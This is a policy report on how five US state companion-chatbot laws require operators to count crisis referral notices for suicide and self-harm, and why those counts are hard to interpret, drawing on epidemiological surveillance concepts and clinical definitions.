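# Defining and counting self-harm incidents in mandated AI safety reporting

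## What the laws require, and the basic terms of surveillance

A companion chatbot is an AI program built to hold a continuing, personal conversation with its user, as a friend or partner might. By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, and at least five of those laws require companies to disclose a yearly number related to suicide and self-harm. The first of the five was the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually cited as SB 243. It applies to operators, the companies that make the chatbots available to users in the state. From 1 July 2027, every operator must report each year how many crisis referral notifications it issued. These are notices that refer users to a suicide hotline, crisis text line or similar service. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention must then post the data online.

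Such a number is easy to misread. A rise from one year to the next could mean that more users were in distress, that more people used the chatbot, or that the company's software showed the notice more readily. Public health officials have faced the same difficulty for decades in counting suicide attempts, injuries and infections, and they have terms for discussing it. In public health, surveillance means the continuous, systematic collection and analysis of data on health events in a population.

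The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states in a single year. Meanwhile, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs were bringing cases that alleged chatbots had caused self-harm, violence and emotional dependency, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's survey of the twelve acts, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). Legislators wanted companies to have a procedure for users in crisis and to provide some public evidence that it was running. The yearly count is meant to be part of that evidence.

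### Five states that require a count

SB 243 bars an operator from letting its chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a referral notice whenever a user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to a plan with intent. Under the reporting section, the operator must report how many of these notices it issued and describe how it detects and responds to suicidal ideation and how it keeps the chatbot from producing responses about it. The report may contain only these items and no personal information. This limit is plainly meant to protect privacy, but it also keeps the number of users or conversations out of the mandated report, and without those figures nobody can tell whether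 50,000 notices is a large number or a small one.

The Washington State Legislature's *Regulating artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026), or HB 2225, requires the operator to publish the count on its website and inside any app that offers the chatbot, rather than report it to the state. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026), a chart of the California, Oregon and Washington acts, describes Washington as having no comparable reporting requirement. That is correct in that Washington requires no formal report, but the operator must still publish the count.

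The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) also has operators publish their yearly report on their own websites, by 31 December. It defines a referral more exactly. The chatbot must give the user contact information and a hyperlink for the national 988 suicide and crisis lifeline. For users whom the operator identifies as under 25, it may offer an accredited youth peer-support line instead. Operators must also plan an "additional intervention" for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after the referral, but the yearly report has no separate line for how often that happens.

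Colorado and Hawaii followed later in 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), the House's April text of HB 26-1263, repeats California's metric almost word for word but requires it to be reported to the attorney general. The final fiscal note on the enacted bill, the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Conversational AI Service Operator Requirements* (2026), confirms that annual reporting starts on 1 July 2027 and that the state must publish the reports. In Hawaii, Governor Green signed SB 3001 on 14 July 2026 (*Gov. Msg. No. 1350*, 2026). That act, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), requires the count to be sent to the health department's behavioral health administration but does not require anyone to publish it, so the public may not see Hawaii's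 figures for years.

| Law | Item counted | Period | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Crisis service provider referral notifications issued | Preceding calendar year | Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data online | 1 July 2027 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Crisis referral notifications issued to users | Preceding calendar year | The public, through the operator's website and app | 1 January 2027 |
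| Oregon SB 1546 | Referrals to the 988 lifeline or a youth line | Calendar year before the report | The public, through a web report | Act in effect 1 January 2027; report due by 31 December each year |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Crisis service provider referral notifications issued | Preceding calendar year | Attorney general, who posts the data online | 1 July 2027 |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | Crisis intervention services provider referrals issued | Preceding calendar year | Health department; no duty to publish | 1 January 2028 |

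As of early December 2026, no operator has had to publish or file any of these counts. Washington's duty begins first, on 1 January 2027, but the law sets no deadline within the year for publishing the figure.

The first reports will be hard to interpret because in four of the five states they cover the "preceding calendar year", 2026, but in three of those states, Washington, Oregon and Colorado, the duty to refer users begins only on 1 January 2027. In California, SB 243 has required operators to show referrals since 1 January 2026, so the duty covers the whole reporting year. A legal note on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, calls it unclear whether Washington operators should count notifications from before the act's effective date. The same doubt arises in Oregon, perhaps more sharply, because the report there covers referrals "under subsection (3)" of an act that was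 not yet in force in 2026. One operator might publish its full 2026 total while another publishes zero, and both could defend their reading of the statute. Hawaii avoids the problem because its first reports will cover 2027, a complete year under an act already in force.

### Which products, which users, which methods

The five acts also cover different products. California defines a companion chatbot as a system capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship across many interactions, and Washington's definition is similar. Gluck points out that definitions based on capability may include tutors and general assistants whose main purpose is something else. Oregon's definition is narrower because it depends on how the system behaves. The system must remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters.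 Hawaii uses nearly the same three conditions. Colorado's definition is broader. According to the legislature's summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the act covers any publicly accessible system that primarily simulates human conversation, subject to a list of exemptions. A company whose general-purpose assistant never raises an emotional subject unprompted could therefore have to report a count in Colorado, and arguably in California and Washington, but not in Oregon or Hawaii.

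SB 243 applies to companies with users in California, but its reporting section does not limit the count to those users. One company could in good faith report a worldwide total while a competitor reports a California total, and both numbers would appear on the state's website. The law does not require the reports to include anything that would let readers distinguish the two.

Four of the five texts use the phrase "evidence-based methods" for detection. California, Colorado and Hawaii apply it to measuring suicidal ideation, and Colorado and Hawaii also apply it to self-harm or its risk. Oregon applies it to detecting what users type. Tobey and colleagues single out Oregon and Hawaii for this kind of clinical language, but the California and Colorado acts also contain it. Washington requires only "reasonable methods", but its scope is wider because it includes eating disorders. California's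 act does not define "evidence-based", so operators there must decide for themselves what satisfies it.

Colorado is the state where the number is most likely to arrive with some context. Its act allows the attorney general to require additional metrics on how well the safeguards work. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page acknowledges that the act gives no further detail on these, and presents rules as a way to make the content of the annual report clear. The resulting draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would oblige operators to set three further items beside the referral count:

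- the total number of conversations in the same period
- a figure for referral accuracy, stated as a share of all referrals
- the operator's size, in five tiers from under 500,000 monthly active users to over 10 million

Under the August 2026 proposals, an operator that had already written a similar report for another state could submit it with an appendix covering the missing items. In practice, this might make Colorado's list a common supplement to California's report. The department issued an interim draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce on 26 October, Crenshaw (2026) complained that companies would see the final rules only shortly before they take effect on 1 January 2027, and asked for at least twelve months between publication and the first obligations.

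Tobey and colleagues find that all twelve state companion-chatbot acts require operators to have a protocol that detects expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and refers the user to help. Some of the acts also require operators to post the protocol on their websites, which gives the public a description of the procedure but no incident count. Among the other seven states, New York has a law already in force that requires a protocol and notices to users but no count. For Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island, Tobey and colleagues record the protocol duty and mention no count, but their survey covers operators' substantive obligations and does not sort the acts by what operators must report. It is therefore safest to say that "at least five" states require a count.

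### How general incident laws differ

A second family of laws requires AI companies to report individual serious incidents, such as a death, within days. Under the state chatbot acts, operators instead count the notices they show over a year, and nobody has to establish whether anything happened to the people who saw them. The incident laws mostly don't fill this gap, so companies would usually not have to report even a user's suicide.

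The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system's malfunction or an incident involving it leads, directly or indirectly, to a person's death or serious harm to health, among other outcomes. A suicide that followed from a chatbot's responses could meet that definition. But the reporting duty in Article 73 applies only to providers of "high-risk" systems, a category made up of listed uses such as hiring, credit and policing, together with AI in certain regulated products. An ordinary companion chatbot is not on the list. Providers under this duty must report a death within ten days of becoming aware of it, once they have established or suspect a causal link. If the chatbot is a medical device, deaths are reported under the medical-device rules instead. Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed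 the high-risk rules it depends on to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A report is more likely under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025 and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. If a chatbot runs on such a model, the duty would fall on the model's developer, which may be a different company from the chatbot's operator.

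In the United States the threshold is far higher. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. They also include deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or a developer's loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely, applies from 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for a report. One person's suicide after conversations with a chatbot that was working as released would ordinarily fall outside both laws' definitions.

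A user's death can therefore go unreported under both families of law. Under the chatbot acts, it affects the reported total only if the user saw a referral notice beforehand. Even then, the total includes only the notice and does not distinguish it from one shown to a novelist researching a scene.

### The vocabulary of surveillance

Epidemiologists use simple terms for these problems, and one example from a block of flats can illustrate them all. Suppose the manager wants to know how many kitchen fires the tenants have. Every kitchen has a smoke alarm that sends a record to the manager's office when it sounds. Over three months, the tenants cook 10,000 dinners.

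Before counting kitchen fires, the manager has to decide what counts as one, including whether burnt toast does, or a pan that flared up for a second and went out by itself. The written rule for deciding this is the **case definition**. There is seldom one correct rule, but two managers who use different rules will get different totals from identical kitchens, and a manager who changes the rule in March cannot compare April with February. Suppose that this manager counts "any flame that someone had to put out", and that there were 10 such fires.

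The count of cases is the **numerator**. On its own it doesn't show how risky the kitchens are, because a bigger block will have more fires. The manager needs a total to divide by, the **denominator**, which here is 10,000 dinners. The manager could instead divide by flats or tenants, but a block where people usually eat out would look safe per flat and perhaps dangerous per dinner.

The alarms sounded for 9 of the 10 fires. The share of true cases that a method finds is its **sensitivity**, here 90 per cent. Of the 9,990 dinners without a fire, the alarms stayed silent through 9,790 and sounded at the other 200 because of steam or toast. The share of non-cases that a method correctly leaves alone is its **specificity**, here about 98 per cent.

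The manager's office, however, has received 209 alarm records, and only 9 of them came from fires. The share of alarms that were true cases, called the **positive predictive value**, is a little over 4 per cent. The figure is low even though the alarms work reasonably well, because dinners are so much more common than fires that even a small error rate on dinners produces far more alarms than the fires do. A manager who reported "209 fires" would overstate the count by a factor of about twenty. If the landlord then fitted less sensitive alarms, the reported number would fall steeply the next quarter without any change in how people cooked.

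The manager could not have learned of the tenth fire from the alarm records. Perhaps the tenant mentioned it, or the fire service sent a note. **Ascertainment** is the process by which an event comes to be known and recorded. It is nearly always incomplete, and it depends on effort and motive. If the manager started knocking on doors every month, the file would show more fires even if the actual number hadn't changed. Epidemiologists call this surveillance bias, a difference in recorded rates that comes from a difference in how hard people looked. If the landlord began to charge tenants for smoke damage, the file would show fewer fires because tenants would have a reason not to report them.

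For a chatbot, the dinners correspond to conversations, the fires to users' real expressions of suicidal thought, and the alarm to the software that decides when to show a referral. The laws in all five states require a count of how often the alarm sounds, which is a numerator, and leave most of the rest to the operator. Colorado's draft rules would add a denominator, and their referral-accuracy figure has the form of a positive predictive value. The draft also defines an evidence-based method as one that researchers have tested for sensitivity and specificity, among other properties. An operator could meet this requirement by citing published trials of a clinical questionnaire, without measuring how many suicidal users its own software misses.

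## What a count of crisis referrals measures

A process measure counts what a health service did, and an outcome measure counts what happened to the people it served. A hospital that wants to prevent falls can count the patients whose balance a nurse checked, which is a process measure, or the patients who fell, which is an outcome measure. One number can change without the other. Nurses might check twice as many patients and see no fewer falls, perhaps because nobody acts on the results.

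A count of crisis referrals is a process measure. It records how many notices an operator's software displayed, not what happened to the users who saw them. Many readers will probably mistake it for a measure of harm or risk, because a state suicide prevention office will publish it and supporters of SB 243 described it in similar terms. Earlier versions of the bill would have required numbers more closely related to harm.

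### How California's metric changed

CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) reproduces the successive texts of the bill. The version that Senator Steve Padilla introduced on 30 January 2025 required operators to report four numbers a year:

- how many times the operator detected suicidal ideation in users who were minors
- how many times a minor whose ideation it had detected attempted suicide
- how many times such a minor died by suicide
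- how many times the chatbot itself brought up suicidal ideation or actions

On 24 March, Padilla removed attempts and deaths, which are outcomes, from the bill. Committee staff did not discuss why in their later analyses. One likely problem with counting them is that an operator seldom learns what happened to a user who stops writing. The same amendments added a duty to refer users to a crisis service, which the January text did not contain. Four days later, Padilla extended the detection count from minors to all users.

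Until September, the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot raised the subject. In the California Legislature's first analysis, on 8 April, Senate Judiciary Committee staff pointed out that the bill did not specify what the department receiving the figures should do with them. They suggested choosing a different recipient and making clear that the third-party auditors must be independent. Padilla redirected the report to the Office of Suicide Prevention, required the office to post the data, and by July had added "independent" to the auditor requirement.

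Trade groups led by TechNet, which represents technology companies, objected that the reports and audits would be costly and do little for users. In the California Legislature's analysis of 8 July, staff of the Assembly's privacy committee replied that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems to detect suicidal ideation, so the companies presumably tracked how often those systems raised a flag. The staff added that audits would ensure that companies were not "grading their own homework".

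A week later, staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee raised a constitutional problem. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court had blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories of speech such as hate speech. The court treated the reports as compelled speech about content, which a state can require only through a narrowly drawn law that serves a compelling interest. The staff warned in the California Legislature's analysis that SB 243 might face the same test, because it made companies identify and count particular things users said. They thought the bill might meet that test because it was narrower than the social media law, it did not require companies to adopt any particular speech policy, and the state clearly has a compelling interest in identifying suicide risk. They reported that Padilla wanted to refine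 the reporting section to fit the court's ruling.

Amendments on 4 September, a week before final passage, replaced the detection count in the reporting section with the number of referral notifications issued. They also replaced the count of times the chatbot raised suicide with a description of the operator's protocols for preventing such responses. They removed the independent audits, postponed the first report to July 2027, and added the sentence that requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The enacted law therefore requires operators to measure suicidal ideation but not to report the measurements.

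The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), a briefing for Assembly members before the floor vote, lists the referral count but gives no reason for the new metric. It also still includes the industry's objection to audits, which the bill no longer required. The new metric does fit the constitutional concern. A referral notice is the company's own act, so a count of notices looks more like a compliance record than a tally of what users said. But the legal benefit may be small, since an operator still has to classify users' speech to decide when to show the notice.

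The loss of the audits drew more attention than the new metric. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support over four changes, quoted in the California Legislature's updated *Senate Third Reading*. They included the end of the audits and the delay to 2027, but not the switch from detections to referrals. The Legislature's final Senate analysis, on 11 September, still quoted a letter from the California State Association of Psychiatrists praising a count of ideation "detected among minor users". By then the count had covered all users for more than five months and had been changed from detections to referrals.

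When the governor signed the bill on 13 October, Senator Steve Padilla's office wrote in *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* that the bill would require annual reporting on "the connection between chatbot use and suicidal ideation". A referral count cannot show that connection. To find it, researchers would have to compare suicidal thoughts among chatbot users and similar people who do not use chatbots, or follow the same people over time. The detection count that the September amendments removed could not have shown the connection either, because it also had no comparison group.

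Losing the count of times the chatbot raised the subject was probably more serious, because that count described the product's own behaviour and might have pointed to a hazard. It would still have needed careful interpretation, since a chatbot that asks a distressed user directly about suicidal thoughts, as a crisis counsellor would, "brings up" suicide just as much as one that encourages it. Audits, at least, returned to the agenda the next year, when the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026) announced in April that two follow-on bills were advancing, with provisions for public incident reporting and for auditing standards from the attorney general.

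### What the number is made of

The referral count is the result of several separate quantities, and it is easier to see what a change might mean once they are written out:

**Referrals issued = (users × share in crisis × share who say so to the chatbot × share detected × referrals per detected user) + false referrals**

Each share applies to the people who remain after the previous step, so the product in brackets is exactly the number of notices shown to users in crisis, without any statistical assumption. "In crisis" here means having suicidal thoughts or self-harming at some point in the year.

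The number of users depends on the operator's commercial success. If a service doubles in size and nothing else changes, its referrals double too.

The share of users in crisis depends largely on who chooses the product. Padilla's office observes that companies market social chatbots to people who are lonely or depressed, so a companion app may well have a higher share of suicidal users than a homework tutor even if it does them no harm. If a chatbot made its users better or worse, the effect would enter the count mainly through this share. But a high share could equally mean that the app attracts people who were already unwell, which operators can only partly control.

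A chatbot's design influences whether users tell it about their suicidal thoughts. People may confide more in a chatbot that remembers them and asks how they are. They may confide less if they expect a notice to interrupt the conversation or fear that the company will alert someone. Referrals could therefore rise because users trust a service more, even if the number of suicidal users stays the same.

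The share detected depends mostly on the operator, which chooses the software and sets how much evidence it needs before it acts. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, notes in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* that SB 243 does not specify what counts as suicidal ideation, so developers must decide which signals in a conversation matter. Detection also depends on how users express themselves. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes pilot studies in which language models responded well to explicit statements of intent but inconsistently to vague or passive ones. In one test, a user wondered about death without mentioning a plan, and the model treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Two operators with the same software could therefore detect different shares if one had more users who spoke indirectly.

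The number of referrals per detected user depends on the operator's rule for showing notices and on how often the user returns to the subject. SB 243 does not specify whether a user who has just seen a notice must be shown another ten minutes later, so one operator might show a notice after every message on the subject and another only once a day.

False referrals are notices shown to people who are not in crisis. Their number depends on the operator's software and the volume of ordinary conversation, and they can outnumber true referrals.

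The public will see only the total. Operators know some of the other quantities, such as how many users they have and how many notices each user saw. Finding the share of users in crisis requires asking users or studying them separately. To estimate the share detected, an operator needs people to check a sample of conversations that its software did not flag.

### Two services with the same need

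Suppose services A and B each have 1,000,000 users, of whom 2,000 express suicidal thoughts to the chatbot during the year. Service A detects 90 per cent of these users and sends three notices to each user it detects. Service B detects 40 per cent and sends one notice to each. Neither has any false alarms.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Users who express suicidal thoughts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
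| Share detected | 90% | 40% |
| Users who see a notice | 1,800 | 800 |
| Notices per detected user | 3 | 1 |
| Referrals reported | 5,400 | 800 |
| Users who express suicidal thoughts and see no notice | 200 | 1,200 |

The two companies have identical users with identical needs, but A counts 5,400 referrals and B counts 800. The gap comes entirely from choices the companies made. A detects 2.25 times as many users and sends each of them three times as many notices, so its count is 2.25 × 3 = 6.75 times as high. A reader who treats referrals as a measure of harm will conclude that A is nearly seven times as dangerous as B, even though B leaves six times as many suicidal users without a referral.

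Equal counts can be just as misleading. If 13,500 of B's users expressed suicidal thoughts, B would also report 5,400 referrals (13,500 × 40% × 1). The state's website would show the same figure for both services, although one had almost seven times as many users who expressed suicidal thoughts.

The death that Padilla cited in support of the bill illustrates the same weakness. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, told his chatbot that he was struggling, and according to Padilla's office, it could not respond with the resources he needed. If that account is right, those conversations would have added nothing to a referral count, and the worse a service is at responding to users like him, the lower its count will be.

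### What a rise, a fall or a zero could mean

Suppose that Service A reports 8,100 referrals the following year, half as many again as before. Any one of these changes would produce that figure:

- The service grows to 1,500,000 users, with the same share expressing suicidal thoughts.
- The service stays the same size, but 3,000 users express suicidal thoughts instead of 2,000.
- The software shows each detected user an average of 4.5 notices instead of three.
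- The software shows 2,700 notices to people who are not in crisis.

A rise in crisis referrals would suggest that users were doing worse only if more of them were expressing suicidal thoughts, and even then they might just have become more willing to talk. For Service B, a rise could be a good sign, because it could come from better detection. If its engineers raised detection from 40 to 90 per cent, its count would climb from 800 to 1,800, and a newspaper could accurately report that crisis referrals had more than doubled.

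A fall in the count is just as hard to interpret. Service A could cut its figure from 5,400 to 1,800 by showing each detected user one notice instead of three, and all of those users would still get a referral. The count would also fall if users recovered, moved to another app, or learned to avoid the words that trigger the notice. An operator could also lower it deliberately by making the software less sensitive. A steady count does not mean that nothing has changed, either. If 2,400 of A's users expressed suicidal thoughts the next year but the software detected only 75 per cent of them, A would again report 5,400.

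A count of zero can be more informative, but only for a large service. At the example's rate, one person a year would express suicidal thoughts on a service with 500 users, so a zero would be unremarkable. On a service with 1,000,000 users, 2,000 people would do so, and a zero would be very hard to explain if the protocol worked at all. Even if the software had only a 1 per cent chance of detecting each of them, independently of the others, the probability that it would miss them all is 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. The operator might still have an innocent explanation, because SB 243 does not define "notification", and a company whose chatbot gives the hotline number in its ordinary replies might decide that it had issued none.

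### The case for counting referrals

Despite these faults, legislators had some good reasons to choose a count like this one. It costs little to produce, because the software that shows the notice can record each display and the total takes little work to compile. The state's health department expected to collect and publish the figures with its existing staff. The California Legislature's earlier *Senate Third Reading* records that the department gave the same assurance when the bill still required a count of detections. Savings to the state therefore do not explain the switch.

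A notice is also a definite event. An investigator with access to the logs could check whether and when the company showed it, whereas two careful readers of the same conversation could disagree about whether the user had exhibited suicidal ideation. The people compiling the total don't have to make a clinical judgement about each user. The software still classifies users roughly, but its mistakes don't make the count of notices wrong.

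The count also adds little to what the operator already knows about its users. Under the January version of the bill, operators would have had to find out which minors had attempted suicide or died, which could have meant contacting families or matching users' names to medical and death records. Hanson points out that detection is itself intrusive, because the operator must infer a user's mental state, and laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act protect such inferences. But the operator has to make them to show a referral, whether or not it counts the referrals afterwards.

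The count of detections that legislators dropped in September would have been little better as a measure of need, because it depends on the same users, disclosures and software as a count of referrals. It would have removed the effect of the display rule, but operators would still have had to decide whether ten messages in one evening were one detection or ten. Independent audits could have helped more if the auditors had tested how many suicidal users the software missed. But the bill required them only to check compliance, and operators would have published only a summary of the results.

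Hanson describes the reports as a way to help policymakers judge whether safety measures are effective in practice. The count alone can't do that, because it doesn't cover what happens after a notice appears on the screen. A number above zero is evidence that the operator has a working mechanism for showing referrals, but not that the notices reach the right people. The count also limits how many users could have received a notice. If a company reports 5,400 notices, at most 5,400 people received one, and probably fewer.

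Comparing one company's counts across years is safer than comparing counts between companies, provided that the company's software, display rule and user base have stayed much the same. Each SB 243 report describes the company's protocols, which partly helps readers check this. If the description changes, a jump in the count may be due to the new protocol. If neither the description nor the size of the service has changed, the company should explain a large jump. It should also explain an implausibly low count. If a service with several million users reported 40 referrals in a year, for example, a regulator would have good reason to ask how its detection works.

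## What counts as suicidal ideation or self-harm

Before an operator's software can detect suicidal ideation, someone has to define it. Clinicians and epidemiologists have worked on shared definitions since at least the early 1970s, when the US National Institute of Mental Health asked a committee to recommend a system of terms. They now agree on most of the vocabulary but still disagree about how much a person's intent to die should matter, and that disagreement alone can greatly change a count of self-harm. State legislatures have mostly left the definitions to operators.

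### From a wish to be dead to a suicide

The standard American vocabulary comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. *Self-directed Violence Surveillance* (Crosby, Ortega and Melanson, 2011) sets out definitions that the CDC had worked on since 2003 with an expert panel and outside reviewers. Its umbrella term, self-directed violence, covers acts with and without intent to die. The paper also includes suicidal ideation, although it is not a behaviour, because it is associated with suicidal acts.

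Hospitals and drug trials often use a second tool, the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS). Its structured questions cover how severe and intense a person's suicidal thoughts are, what the person has done, and how much physical harm resulted. In the table below, the entries for attempt and suicide follow the CDC's *Definitions*, and the finer divisions of thoughts and near-attempts follow the Columbia scale.

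| Term | Meaning | Thought or act |
|---|---|---|
| Passive death wish | A wish to be dead or not to wake up, without thoughts of killing oneself | Thought |
| Active ideation | Thoughts of killing oneself | Thought |
| Intent | Some intention of acting on those thoughts, or, when judging an act, some wish to die from it | Thought |
| Plan | Details of an attempt that the person has at least partly worked out | Thought |
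| Preparatory act | A step towards an attempt, such as writing a goodbye note | Act |
| Aborted attempt | The person starts towards an attempt but stops before any harm | Act |
| Interrupted attempt | Another person or an outside event stops the attempt before any harm | Act |
| Suicide attempt | A non-fatal, potentially injurious act towards oneself with any intent to die, whether or not injury results | Act |
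| Non-suicidal self-injury | Deliberate injury to oneself without intent to die | Act |
| Suicide | Death from an injurious act towards oneself with any intent to die | Act |

The Columbia scale grades suicidal ideation in five steps: a wish to be dead, general thoughts of killing oneself, thoughts that include a possible method, thoughts with some intention of acting, and a specific plan with the intention of carrying it out. A person may have worked out the details without meaning to act, or may mean to act without having worked them out. An operator whose software responds from the first step will probably report far more cases than one whose software waits for the fourth, though both could truthfully tell the state that they based their method on the Columbia scale.

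Specialists define these terms differently. Under the CDC's definition, an attempt need not cause any injury. *Urgent Psychiatric Consultations for Suicidal Ideation and Behaviors in Italian Adolescents* counted an act as an attempt only if it caused some damage. An Australian study of emergency records, *Comparison of the Victorian emergency minimum dataset (VEMD) human intent coding descriptor*, used two definitions. The narrow one covered only attempts, and the broad one added preparatory acts, including cases where the patient or someone else stopped the act before it could do harm.

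The CDC's wording of the intent requirement has changed slightly, from "any intent to die" on an earlier web page to "an intent to die" in a later version of its *Definitions*. The earlier wording clearly includes someone who was ambivalent about dying, and the later wording probably does too, although a strict reader could exclude that person.

According to a summary from the Indian Health Service, the CDC also advises against several common terms. It prefers "suicidal thoughts and suicidal behavior" to "suicidality", which combines the two, and it rejects "suicide gesture" and "manipulative act" because they imply a judgement about the person's intent. The advice about "suicidality" is useful for chatbot reports, where a single total could easily combine passing thoughts with accounts of attempts.

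Crosby and colleagues caution that they defined most of their terms only in a general sense, and that the definitions don't translate directly to household surveys. Chat logs differ from hospital records even more than surveys do, because survey respondents all answer the same questions, while chatbot users write whatever comes to mind.

### The disagreement over intent

In Britain, self-harm is usually counted whatever the motive. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, defines self-harm as intentional self-poisoning or injury, irrespective of the apparent purpose. Researchers who monitor self-harm at hospitals in Oxford, Manchester and Derby count cases the same way. Much American practice separates suicidal acts from non-suicidal ones, and psychiatrists in the United States have considered making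 non-suicidal self-injury a separate diagnosis.

The British case is partly that intent is hard to establish. People often have several motives at once, or cannot say afterwards what they wanted. Crosby and colleagues concede that a person's view of their own intent can change within a few hours. They add that guilt and shame may keep patients from admitting that an act was deliberate, and that health staff often lack the training to draw out and record an accurate account. A count that depends on intent will therefore vary with who questions the patient, when they do it, and how skilfully.

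British researchers also doubt that the two groups are distinct. The same person may harm themselves with intent to die on one occasion and without it on another. People treated in hospital for self-harm are much more likely than others to die by suicide later, even if they said they had not wanted to die. Labelling these patients "non-suicidal" might lead staff to take them less seriously.

The American argument for separating the two kinds of act is that they often call for different responses. A teenager who injures herself to cope with distress may need a different treatment from one who tried to die, and hospitalizing the first as a suicide risk could harm her. Non-suicidal self-injury is also more common among young people than attempted suicide, so a combined total could hide a rise in attempts. Crosby and colleagues accept that sorting acts by intent is difficult but call the information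 essential for clinical and public health decisions.

The American side has the better argument for recording intent, but the British approach of counting all self-harm together works better when the evidence of intent is poor. The CDC's scheme partly combines the two. Alongside suicidal and non-suicidal acts, it includes undetermined self-directed violence, which, as the Indian Health Service reproduces it, applies when suicidal intent "is unclear on the available evidence". Emergency departments in the Australian state of Victoria also choose between three codes: suicide attempt, non-suicidal self-injury, and self-harm whose intent staff cannot determine. Adding the three gives the British figure, but a British total can't be separated into the American figures unless the hospital also noted intent.

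The two traditions have had some contact. Keith Hawton of Oxford, a leading figure in the British hospital monitoring, was one of the outside reviewers of the CDC definitions.

The undetermined category matters more for operators than for hospitals. A nurse can ask a patient what he wanted to happen, but if a user writes only that he hurt himself last night, the software can't tell whether it was a suicide attempt or non-suicidal self-injury. If operators are required to choose one, their reports will contain guesses.

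### What new labels did to a drug-safety question

In 2003 and 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was investigating whether antidepressants made some children and teenagers suicidal. The evidence came from reports of adverse events in clinical trials, and each pharmaceutical company had labelled the events in its own trials. One company might call an event a suicide attempt when another would have called it an accident or a minor injury. The FDA asked researchers at Columbia University to have independent experts reclassify all the events under a single set of rules.

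Posner, Oquendo and colleagues (2007) describe the result in *Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA)*. The companies supplied accounts of 427 events from 25 paediatric trials. Nine suicide specialists took part, with three independently rating each event. The accounts they read did not show whether the patient had taken the drug or a placebo.

The C-CASA guidelines distinguish suicidal acts and thoughts from self-injury without suicidal intent, and from accidents and medical events. They have separate categories for self-injury with unknown intent and for cases with too little information. *Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies*, a later study of children's emergency visits, followed the guidelines by keeping the most severe category when a child's record fit more than one. An operator would need a similar rule for a conversation in which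 a user mentions both an old injury and a present plan.

The specialists changed whether an event counted as possibly suicidal in 38 of 427 cases, about 9 per cent. They added 26 events that the companies had not labelled suicidal and removed 12 that the companies had, a net gain of 14. Yet the number of events classed as suicide attempts fell by about half. The companies had therefore missed some suicidal events and also overcounted suicide attempts.

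The relabelling had a much smaller effect on the risk estimate. Using the new labels, the FDA's Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin (2006) combined 24 trials and found that suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.95 times as frequent among patients on the drugs as among those on placebo, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.28 to 2.98. An earlier FDA review, which relied on the companies' labels, had also found that the risk nearly doubled. The relabelling gave regulators firmer grounds for their conclusion.

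A likely reason is that the trials had a comparison group. Suppose a drug group and a placebo group are the same size, and 20 patients on the drug and 10 on the placebo have events labelled "attempt". If a stricter definition cuts these counts to 10 and 5, the drug group still has twice as many. A chatbot operator's yearly count has no comparison group, so a change in the definition would directly change the published number.

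The FDA went on to standardise the questions as well as the labels. According to *Suicide related events and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder treatments*, the agency recommended in 2010 that all trials in psychiatric populations use an assessment that maps onto C-CASA, and cited the Columbia scale as suitable. Trial staff would then ask every participant simple, predefined questions during the trial, so nobody would have to reconstruct a patient's intent years later from a few lines in a file. The state chatbot laws do not standardise questions in this way.

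### What the statutes leave open

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) does not define any of the things a user must express to trigger a referral. For example, "expressing self-harm" might mean reporting an injury, describing an urge, or merely raising the subject. The duty to use evidence-based methods applies only to measuring suicidal ideation, so an operator may use any method to detect self-harm.

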